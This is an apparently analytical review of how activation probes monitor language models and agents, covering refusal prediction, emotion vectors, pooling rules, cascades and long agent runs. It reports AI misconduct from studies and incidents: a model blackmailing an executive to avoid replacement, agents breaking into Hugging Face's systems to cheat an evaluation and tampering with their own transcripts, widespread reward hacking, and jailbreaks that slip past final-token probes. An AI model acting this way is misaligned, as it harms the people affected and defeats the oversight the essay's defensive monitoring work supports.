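In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether reasoning models wait until they have thought about a request to decide whether to refuse it. They used four open models, 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones. They trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, while a classifier that used only the text of that token did little better than chance.

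They then trained separate probes at 20 positions in the prompt. In all four models, the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. The researchers left out the template's own tokens, so the rise seems to begin before the assistant marker. The early tokens of a request often don't determine whether it is acceptable, so a late rise does not mean the model could have judged the request sooner.

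The reasoning seldom changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues cut it off after its first 20% and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They scored how much the answers disagreed using

4q(1 − q)

where q is the share that refused. The score is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when half refuse. Coin flips would average 0.875 with eight answers, but the models scored below 0.2. Turning reasoning on or off changed the most common outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

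The probe may have detected only how harmful a request seemed, rather than a decision. Requests that seem more harmful are more likely to end in refusal, so such a probe would still predict many outcomes. Ri and colleagues scored harmful and benign prompts separately, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* seems at first to contradict these results. In six reasoning models, harm remained decodable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The MLPs' push towards refusal was weak at the 25%, 50% and 75% points, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the visible answer. With reasoning turned off, the median at that position was 13.9.

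Ri and colleagues predicted the eventual outcome, whereas *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* measured support for a refusal word as the next word. While a model is reasoning, its next word is seldom "Sorry", even if it eventually refuses. Han and colleagues found the same difference between the final answer and the next word in their puzzle experiments. A monitor that detects imminent refusal would therefore respond at the start of the answer, but a probe for the outcome could work much earlier.

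Models rarely change course in their own reasoning, but giving them different reasoning can change an outcome that was predictable early on. When Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B ready-made reasoning that treated a benign request as suspicious, the model refused in all 7 cases. Reasoning in the opposite direction changed 6 of 10 refusals into acceptances.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

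Anthropic's researchers found a similar split between content and reply in a study of emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions:

v(emotion) = average activation for that emotion − average across emotions

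The researchers removed variation that also appeared in neutral text and used the resulting emotion vector as a probe. A strong reading for "terrified" means that the model is representing that concept. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, and the researchers take no position on whether it could.

One test compared two messages that differed by a single digit. In each, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit. In later layers, the activation for "terrified" was stronger for the larger dose on the user's tokens, and the difference peaked sharply at the assistant marker.

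The user expressed only relief, so the reading on the user's tokens must reflect the model's assessment of the situation. The model computed the danger at read time, although no word in the message states it. The peak at the marker probably also reflects the worried reply the model was preparing. The example is a single pair of messages, and the model needed only general knowledge about the drug to recognise the danger.

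To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotional tone. In one, the user has put a whole retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers compared readings at the full stop near the end of the message with readings at the marker, which in this format is the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). "Loving" rose at the marker in every case, as if the model was preparing a caring reply whatever the user expressed.

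The model then wrote 20 tokens of each reply. Emotion readings at the marker correlated with those in the reply at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the full stop, so the marker is the better place to predict the reply's tone. Both figures come from only eight messages, and the full stop comes before the closing question, "What do you think?"

Activation at the marker also predicted a more serious behaviour, blackmail. In one test scenario, an assistant facing restriction or replacement can blackmail the executive responsible. Across six versions of the prompt, with 50 runs each, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active at the marker in versions that led to more blackmail. In one version, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting it reduced it to zero.

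The researchers applied the vector throughout the run, so the experiment does not show that the activation at the marker caused the behaviour. They also used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often detected that it was being tested.

In another experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's tokens made the model more likely to choose it, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely. Later tokens can therefore use an evaluation stored at the content's tokens. However, the request for a preference came before the activities in the prompt, so the model already had it in context when processing them.

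Smaller studies have found emotion vectors in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that the vectors in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B also run from negative to positive emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that a base Gemma model's vectors mostly favour words related to the right emotion. These results support the method, but neither study tested when the readings appear.

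### The search for a persistent state

The emotion vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the current words. Sofroniew and colleagues used 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and are then mentioned again. At a word that referred to one of them, such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to store the emotion with the person and retrieve it when the person is next mentioned, much as the lookback mechanism retrieves a drink.

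A monitor for the assistant's own state would be simpler to build if that state were present at every token. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could identify a speaker's emotion even when the current words were unrelated to it. They generated dialogues under five conditions, each with an introduction that described how a character felt, and trained one classifier to choose among 15 emotions. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues was far above the 6.7% expected from guessing.

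| Dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| The speaker hides it | 76.0% |
| The speaker discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The speaker writes a story | 76.0% |
| The speaker discusses other people | 82.6% |

The classifier did much worse on natural documents. Its scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They concluded that if a persistent state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly or holds it in the keys and values of earlier tokens until attention retrieves it.

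Such a state may still exist despite the failure, because a linear classifier could miss a nonlinear one or fail to transfer to other text. Natural documents may also contain few passages where a speaker has a strong emotion unrelated to the topic, so low scores might be correct. A more sensitive test would use natural conversations in which the speaker's emotion is known independently. The researchers could also check the classifier's sensitivity with an artificial signal, as Han and colleagues did.

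If the model holds the state in keys and values, a monitor would have to sample when the model retrieves it. Sampling at an unrelated token would show little, even if the state could affect the assistant's next decision.

### Harm that depends on a later request

There is good evidence that models represent the harm in a request by the time it ends, and that the tokens just before the reply contain signs of how the model will behave. There is much less evidence about harm that arises only when a request makes earlier content relevant, as in the running example. None of these studies varied an earlier note while keeping a harmless-looking request the same.

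In the closest example from the emotion study, a user asks the assistant to check a contract "I attached", but there is no attachment. Detecting the problem requires comparing the request with the rest of the transcript. The "surprised" vector was weak on the user's message and rose sharply only when the model detected, in its written reasoning, that the file was missing. A monitor at P2 would have missed this, but this is one transcript, chosen from those with the highest readings.

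In the emotion study, the model retrieved a person's emotion when that person was mentioned again, which suggests that models can bring earlier information to the token where it matters. But the running example also requires an inference from that information, which the study did not test.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This is another reason to doubt that a probe trained on openly harmful requests would respond to an innocent request to clear staging, even if the model's activations represent the danger.

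A probe for the model's upcoming behaviour has a different weakness. At the marker, it may detect that the agent is about to warn the user, but if the agent has overlooked the note, the probe will detect only ordinary compliance.

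## Monitors that read one token, pool over many, or follow the response

A monitor's performance is also evidence about when a model makes its judgments. Researchers have compared monitors that read one late token, pool scores over many tokens, or keep sampling during the reply. The tests used single exchanges, where one prompt or conversation leads to one reply, and mostly requests that are harmful in themselves, so the results bear only indirectly on the note about the shared database.

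### Requests that a final-token probe misses

A final-token probe reads one activation per prompt, after prefill and before the reply begins. That activation can draw on the whole prompt, so in principle the design loses no information. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes of this kind that were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Their design followed SafeSwitch, an earlier system in which a final-token probe controls when to switch on a component that makes the model refuse. The tests used new harmful requests, the same requests inside jailbreak templates that add role play or other misleading framing, and harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but are safe to answer.

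| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but raise the already high false-positive rates. Larger probes did not reliably help. When Doda widened the probe's inner layer from 64 units to 1,024, jailbreak detection rose to 78.0% in Llama but fell to 55.7% in OLMo3.

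Doda also measured how much of the difference between two groups of prompts the probe could use. This was calculated by taking the vector between the two groups' average activations and finding the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace the probe reads. The share was 9.0% to 12.6% for plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The lower range is not far above the 1.6% expected for a random direction (64 dimensions out of 4,096). The probe could therefore use very little of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, although some of that difference must come from the templates rather than the harm.

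Doda then ran the same probes on every token of the missed prompts. Token matching located the original request in 87 of the 250 prompts missed in Llama, 65 of 118 in Mistral and 127 of 328 in OLMo3 (35% to 55% of the misses). In all of these prompts, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere in the request. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token.

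The results on harmless prompts weaken this evidence for sampling the content's own tokens. In Llama, the highest token score in each XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the final token. A high score somewhere in a request therefore doesn't show that the model recognised harm there. The probes were trained on final tokens, so their scores may mean little at other positions. When Doda flagged every prompt with at least one high-scoring token, the rule caught all the jailbreaks but also flagged all the XSTest prompts, in all three models.

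A second experiment gives better evidence. Doda reduced each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Such a model treats a sequence as moving between a few hidden states, here two, each of which tends to produce certain activations. The score for a prompt with T tokens is

s = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

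where z₁ to z_T are the reduced activations at the user's tokens. The higher the score, the better the sequence fits the harmful prompts. This trajectory model flagged 97.0% to 98.1% of the jailbreaks and caught between 89.8% and 94.5% of those that the final-token probe had missed. It also flagged fewer XSTest prompts: 9.5% for Llama, 15.0% for Mistral and 6.0% for OLMo3.

The user's tokens therefore hold information that separates most missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm is clearer at the end of the request than at the assistant marker. However, Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same templates, so the trajectory model may partly be detecting the templates. It also differs from the final-token probe in both classifier type and sampling positions. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished monitor.

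### How pooling combines scores

A monitor that reads many tokens needs a rule for combining the token scores into one. Suppose a linear probe gives token t a score of zₜ = w·xₜ + b before the sigmoid, so a positive score means a predicted probability of harm above 0.5. These are the common rules for a transcript of T tokens.

| Pooling rule | Transcript score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_T) / T |
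| Maximum | maxₜ zₜ |
| Rolling window of k tokens | maxₜ (zₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + zₜ) / k |
| Softmax-weighted | Σₜ aₜzₜ, where aₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ) |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜzₜ, where aₜ = exp(mₜ) / Σₛ exp(mₛ) and mₜ = u·xₜ |

Softmax weighting gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Attention pooling uses a separate learned vector u to set the weights, so a token with a low score can still carry a lot of weight.

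Mean pooling can hide a short harmful passage in a long transcript. Suppose 20 tokens score +5 and the other 9,980 score −3. The mean is

(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 3) / 10,000 = −2.984

Without the harmful passage, the transcript's score before the sigmoid would be −3. The passage raises the score after the sigmoid from 0.047 to 0.048, a change no practical threshold could detect. Maximum pooling gives +5, or 0.993 after the sigmoid.

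Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness, because a single mistaken token is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose each token of a harmless transcript has an independent 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold. Over 5,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

so the monitor would flag about 99% of harmless transcripts. To keep the rate at 1%, it would need a per-token error of about two in a million. Neighbouring tokens tend to share errors, so the real rate would be lower than this calculation suggests, but it would still rise with length.

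Averaging over a rolling window is a compromise between reading one token and pooling over the whole transcript. With a window of ten tokens, one token at +5 and nine at −3 give a mean of −2.2, and at least four of the ten must score +5 for the mean to be positive. A harmful passage of 20 consecutive tokens at +5 still fills the window and gives a mean of +5. But the monitor can miss harm that shows in only two or three tokens or is scattered across the transcript.

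Softmax weighting reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it. In the 10,000-token transcript it gives +3.85, because each harmful token has e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times the weight of a harmless one. With the same 20 harmful tokens in a million-token transcript, the harmless tokens have more total weight and the score falls to −2.55. Attention pooling gives the same results if its attention scores mₜ differ by 8 between harmful and harmless tokens. A probe that works well on short prompts can therefore fail on very long ones even though it scores each token just as well.

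### Long prompts to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on very long ones. They built the long prompts by surrounding coding requests with whole software repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, a harmful cybersecurity request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

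| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

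The mean and attention probes missed most attacks, as expected from dilution. The running average gives equal weight to the newest score and the previous average, so the last three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight. This smooths the scores only slightly, which may explain its false alarms. MultiMax learns several scoring vectors, takes each one's maximum score over the transcript, and adds up these maximums. It missed almost no attacks but flagged many harmless prompts.

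The rolling-window probe, which the researchers chose for further tests, weights tokens by attention within each ten-token window and takes the highest window score. It achieved low false-positive and false-negative rates without long training examples. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory.

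The rolling-window probe did slightly worse than the ordinary attention probe on public datasets where the training and test texts were alike, with a median AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.983. The chosen probe also missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, which start out harmless and gradually become malicious, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain the higher miss rate. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text directly, also missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks.

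To compare monitors overall, Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error in which flagging an ordinary, non-cyber prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. The chosen probe scored 2.64%, between Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04% and the smaller Flash Lite at 3.71%. The paper states that the best probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results table both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower errors. The margins are small and the uncertainty is wide, so the probes' main advantage is that they cost less to run.

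### Evidence spread across the whole text

The ranking reversed for a different detection target. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included medical records, tool use and requests for harmful help. Mean, softmax and attention pooling worked best. The last-token probe consistently did badly. Maximum and rolling-window pooling also did worse, except on one set of medical dialogues, where a few words may have been enough to show the stakes.

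McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation depend on most of its tokens, so rules that look at only a few lose too much information. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that the test conversations averaged only about 300 tokens, so there were few irrelevant tokens to dilute the mean. The same mean probe would probably fail at Gemini's million-token scale.

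The probe on the last token did worse than an average over all the tokens, even though the last token could attend to the whole conversation. This counts against the view that a model brings together whatever matters by the end of the text. One possible reason is that a model has to decide whether to refuse before it replies, but doesn't need a general assessment of the stakes. The experiment can't show whether the model lacked such an assessment at the last token or held it in a form that didn't carry over from synthetic prompts to real ones.

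The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. In an online account of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that adding 32 examples from the setting where the monitor will run raised the average AUROC to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. They also list failures, including a false alarm over someone who took a food delivery through an emergency exit.

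### Alarming words in harmless text

He and colleagues studied this kind of false alarm in conversations about biology and chemistry, where experts use the same vocabulary as people seeking weapons. Their starting point was the sliding-window probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which averages scores over 16 tokens. During training, that probe gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so a few alarming words can dominate what it learns. He and colleagues instead trained on the average of the eight highest windows:

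z_sequence = (1/8) × (sum of the eight largest window means)

They also penalised scores that varied widely within a harmless exchange, to discourage isolated spikes. Applying the same penalty to harmful exchanges tended to make the probe worse, because most tokens in a harmful exchange are harmless and the evidence of harm can look like a spike.

The main metric was a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the low rates needed in practice count for more. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, this score was 65.4% for the original probe, 78.8% with the eight-window rule, and 82.2% with the penalty as well. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, which would have hidden most of the improvement.

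The eight-window rule does not guarantee evidence from several places, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and the eight highest-scoring windows can all contain the same alarming word. The rule may therefore help by spreading the training signal over more windows. In use, the monitor follows a running average of the window scores instead of applying the rule. A slow average, in which each new window counts for 10%, worked better than faster ones.

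He and colleagues also tested the rolling-window attention design that did well on Gemini's long prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 93.4% at separating red-team attacks from ordinary chat, close to the new probe's 96.0%. On biology conversations with both permitted and prohibited requests, it scored 19.6%, compared with 53.5% for softmax weighting and 68.3% for the new probe. A developer who tests pooling rules only against everyday conversations could choose one that fails with expert users.

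None of the probes fully solved the problem. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous agents, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, and every probe did worse on these prompts. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier showed a similar drop, so this weakness is not unique to probes.

Results depended on the choice of activation as well as the choice of token. On the chemistry tests, probes on the MLPs' outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream, depending on the model. Most of the monitors in this section read the residual stream, so some may have seemed to fail at a given position because they didn't read the best activation there.

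### Following the response

Two replies to the same request can differ completely, and Chua and colleagues found that a reply can show signs of harm that the model did not detect in the prompt. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for the reply stage, the equivalent of P4, in models that process both images and text.

At every step of the reply, a linear classifier reads the final layer's activation at the latest token. If the score passes 0.8, the system switches on a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to turn an unsafe answer into a refusal or a safe alternative. The adapter stays on for eight tokens, and each new crossing restarts the count. It takes effect one token later because the model has already computed the next token's probabilities when the classifier scores the activation. Ma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict harm before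 it appears by labelling the activation just before the first clearly risky token.

To test whether the classifier responds to the answer and not only to the request, they gave it safe and unsafe openings of replies to the same prompts. It found 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe. Since both openings in each pair followed the same prompt, the classifier must have used the reply. But the safe openings refused or redirected the request, while the unsafe ones showed willingness to comply, so a classifier that read only the text could probably have told them apart too. The model also prepares its next word in the final layer, so the score may partly reflect whether that word will be "sorry" or "sure" rather than a judgment of harm. Han and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their puzzles.

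Ma and colleagues also sorted the first activation in each reply by its cause. In most cases, the user's input was already clearly harmful. Drift towards harm in the answer was much rarer, at 3.40% on one safety benchmark and 1.01% on another for the smallest Qwen model. False alarms on harmless content made up between 3.87% and 7.95% of first activations, depending on the model and benchmark.

These shares don't show that a prompt monitor would have caught nearly everything. The benchmarks consist largely of risky requests, so the input was bound to be the most common cause. The sorting also attributes a case to the input even if the monitor fired only after the model began to comply. In ordinary traffic, where few requests are harmful, false alarms would make up a larger share of the times the monitor fires.

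Following the response helps even when the request is openly harmful, because the system can leave the model alone when it is already refusing. With Qwen3.5-9B, SafeRI raised the average safety score from 86.6 to 88.9, while the general ability score barely changed, from 67.9 to 67.6. Keeping its adapter on all the time raised safety to 89.4 but cut general ability to 60.4. In a small test on harmful prompts, the monitor and adapter together added 19% to the response time.

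A monitor for a growing reply can use any of the pooling rules, including attention. For attention, it only has to keep two running totals, Σ exp(mₜ)zₜ and Σ exp(mₜ), and divide the first by the second after each token. But if the monitor can raise an alarm after any token, it is in effect taking the maximum score over all its checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless reply of 300 tokens would set off the monitor 26% of the time. Lowering that rate would require smoothing or a higher threshold.

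### Cascades

Probes need little compute, but language-model classifiers are usually more accurate, so several of these studies combine them in a cascade. The probe scores every transcript, and the classifier checks only the uncertain ones. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The monitor passes transcripts that score below τ₁, flags those above τ₂, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. Their best combination sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. With fewer referrals, the cascade could still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

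Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. A language model that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 900 on its own, with 9,990 false alarms. Now put a probe in front of it that passes on 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. If the two make independent mistakes, the result is

- 50,900 requests for the language model to check, about 5% of the total
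- 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 855 harmful requests caught
- 999,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false alarms

The cascade removes about 95% of the false alarms and 95% of the cost, and misses 45 more harmful requests.

Those extra misses depend on the sampling position, because the second stage only receives transcripts that the probe flags. If the attackers use jailbreaks and the first stage is a final-token probe that catches 63.6% of them, as in Doda's OLMo3 test, the cascade catches only about 572 of the 1,000. A better language model in the second stage can't recover the attacks that the probe missed. The first stage should therefore use the positions and pooling rules that miss the fewest attacks, even if they raise more false alarms than would be acceptable from a probe used alone.

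Assuming that the two stages make independent mistakes is also optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding even a weak language model to a probe improved the results, so the two make partly different errors. But in He and colleagues' tests, alarming words in harmless text caused false positives in both the probes and the fine-tuned classifier. A second stage would remove fewer of these than it would if the errors were independent.

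A cascade also needs a sensible way to decide which transcripts are uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the transcripts whose scores were closest to the median and averaged the two monitors' scores. This worked on test sets in which half the examples were high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between the classes. If only one transcript in a thousand is harmful, the median falls among the harmless ones, and the rule would send the language model ordinary conversations. Setting thresholds on realistic traffic avoids this problem.

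The stages can also sit inside a single probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms for combinations of two or more of the activation's numbers:

s = b + w·x + xᵀW₂x + …

The monitor computes the linear part first, then computes the further terms only for prompts where the answer is still unclear. This gave much the same accuracy as always computing every term and used little more compute than the linear probe.

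However, the full version improved on the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 points in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, across four models. Each prompt's x was also the mean of its tokens' activations. If a short harmful passage hardly changes that mean, the linear part may assign high confidence to the wrong label, and the monitor will stop before computing the extra terms. A more complex probe can't recover evidence lost in averaging, though Oldfield and colleagues' method could in principle use another pooling rule.

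### False alarms from several positions

Doda's results suggest sampling more of the prompt, and SafeRI's suggest continuing into the reply, but every additional position gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor has separate probes at P1, P2, P3 and P4, each of which flags 1% of harmless transcripts. If their errors are independent, the monitor as a whole flags

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

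If all four probes always make the same mistakes, the combined rate stays at 1%. For probes on the same transcript, the rate will usually fall somewhere in between. To guarantee a total of no more than 1% whatever the overlap, the developer could allow each probe a rate of 0.25%, but the probes would then miss more harm at every position.

It is usually better to combine the scores before setting a threshold. A small classifier can learn how much weight to give the score from each of the four positions, and the developer can then choose one threshold using whole harmless transcripts. This accounts for any overlap between the errors. The transcripts need to be as long as those the monitor will be used on, because a threshold chosen for the maximum over 300 tokens will be too low for the maximum over a million.

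Requiring probes at two positions to flag a transcript also reduces false alarms. With four independent probes, each with a 1% false-positive rate, at least two would flag the same harmless transcript only about 0.06% of the time. The rule suits harmful requests that the model answers, because both the request and the reply should show signs of harm. In the running example, though, neither the note nor the request looks harmful on its own, and the combination may be detectable at only one position, such as the command to clear the database. A monitor that required a second flag would then let that command run.

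## Monitoring agents across long runs

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, and other software runs it and adds the output to the transcript. The model processes this output before it writes anything else, so every step includes a short prefill and then some generation. In the running example, the engineer's note arrived as a tool output, forty steps before the request to clear the staging database. A monitor for single exchanges has one prompt and one reply to sample, while an agent's monitor has to choose what to sample at every step, often before anyone can know which text will matter.

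### Text the agent reads and text it writes

A monitor that follows the response samples only the tokens that the model generates, which may be a small part of an agent's transcript. If each of the forty steps adds 2,000 tokens of tool output and 200 generated tokens, the monitor samples 8,000 of 88,000 tokens, or 9%, and never reads P1.

This gap is harmless if the model retrieves the note from the cache as it writes the command and represents the danger in its activations, because a monitor should then be able to decode the danger at P4. If the model doesn't connect the note to the command, a monitor that reads only the later activations has no other way to access the note.

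To go back to P1, a developer can save some data from every token as the model reads it. At each layer, the residual stream of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 8,192 numbers per token, which take up 16,384 bytes. The options for what to save from the 88,000-token run differ greatly in size.

| What the monitor saves | Size | What it can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all 80 layers | 115 GB | Any probe |
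| Activations at one layer | 1.4 GB | Any probe for that layer |
| 64 numbers per token, compressed from one layer | 11 MB | Probes that need only those numbers |
| Scores from ten probes | 1.8 MB | The ten properties chosen in advance |
| The text | About 0.4 MB | Any probe, once the model has processed the text again |

Saving full activations is impractical for a large developer. According to *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, a recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. If each were as long as this example, one layer of activations for all of them would fill almost 700 million gigabytes.

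Saving the text is the most flexible of the low-overhead options. Because attention is causal, a second pass over it with the same model reproduces the activations at P1, apart from small numerical differences, and the pass can stop at the end of the note. The amount of computation depends on how often the monitor does this. A monitor that reprocessed the whole transcript after every step would read 2,200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) ≈ 1.8 million tokens, about 20 times the length of the run. It could instead reprocess the transcript only before commands that are hard to undo.

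### When the context is summarised

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and a long run can exceed the limit. Agent software then drops the oldest steps or has the model write a summary to replace them. The software also discards the cache entries for the old text, so later activations depend only on any summary and the remaining text.

If the summary keeps the fact that the two sites share a database, a probe can read the tokens that state this fact in place of the original note, as the model writes or processes them. But if the summary records only that the agent "checked the staging configuration", no probe at P2, P3 or P4 can detect the danger, even with a more capable model, because nothing in the context distinguishes this run from one where the databases are separate. The same loss occurs when an agent hands the deletion to a second agent that has its own context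 and never received the note.

This is the best practical reason to sample at read time. Once the note has disappeared, the monitor can use it only if it sampled the note earlier or kept the text for the model to process again. An alarm at P1 would still go off in every run with such a note, but the monitor can use the score to decide what to keep. Suppose a probe detects facts that restrict what the agent can safely do later, and marks 5% of tool outputs. Over forty steps, the monitor would keep two passages on average. When the agent proposes a deletion, the monitor could give those passages to a separate classifier. A false positive at P1 then adds only a little text for the classifier to read, so the threshold can be much lower than for an alarm.

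Such a probe might not work, since a model may not represent "this restricts later actions" when it reads the note. A narrower probe for shared systems is safer. The note alone is enough to determine whether two sites share a database, and Waldis and colleagues found that properties determined by a text alone are decodable at that text's tokens.

The monitor can sample again while the model writes the summary, because the note is still in the context and the model has to select what to keep. This is query-time computation, with the instruction to summarise as the query. The model may still leave out the note, because nobody has mentioned a deletion yet. The monitor could compare the summary with the passages it marked earlier and restore any that are missing.

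The transcript has to be stored where the agent can't change it, because a second pass over an altered transcript would produce activations that the model never had during the run. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire reports that models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

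### OpenAI's first layer

OpenAI uses activation probes as the first stage of a cascade that monitors its internal agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) calls the probes "Layer 0". The later stages are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, people.

In an earlier announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that the probes run "at every sampled token". A model generates text by sampling one token at a time, so the phrase most naturally refers to the tokens that the agent writes. In the running example, these would be the command at P4 and any reasoning before it. OpenAI does not state there whether the probes also read tool outputs, how they treat context that the agent has summarised, which layers they use or how they combine scores.

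If the probes do skip tool outputs, the later stages can make up for some of the loss, because they check the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. But they receive only what the probes escalate. An agent that breaks into a system will often internally represent its actions as a break-in, which a probe on its written tokens could detect. If an agent clears the staging database without recalling the note, however, it may represent the command as routine maintenance, and the case might never reach the second stage.

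Speed is another limit. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The system pages staff about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, and they should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false positive within another 30 minutes. This could interrupt an intrusion that takes hours. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a monitor meant to prevent such accidents would have to hold the command until it had been checked.

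The whole system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Most of this probably goes to the later stages, since the probes for Gemini use so little. In August, OpenAI required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a more capable model, it required the monitoring for every use with tools.

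### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory when the instructions were to solve the problem independently. This definition is broad, which may partly explain the high rate.

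The researchers found the signal by subtracting the average activation for honest examples from the average for hacking ones, much as Zhao and colleagues did with harmless and harmful requests. The examples were simple, synthetic code, but Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that monitors of the written reasoning miss.

To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. The direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure, since neither passage is code with a rigged test.

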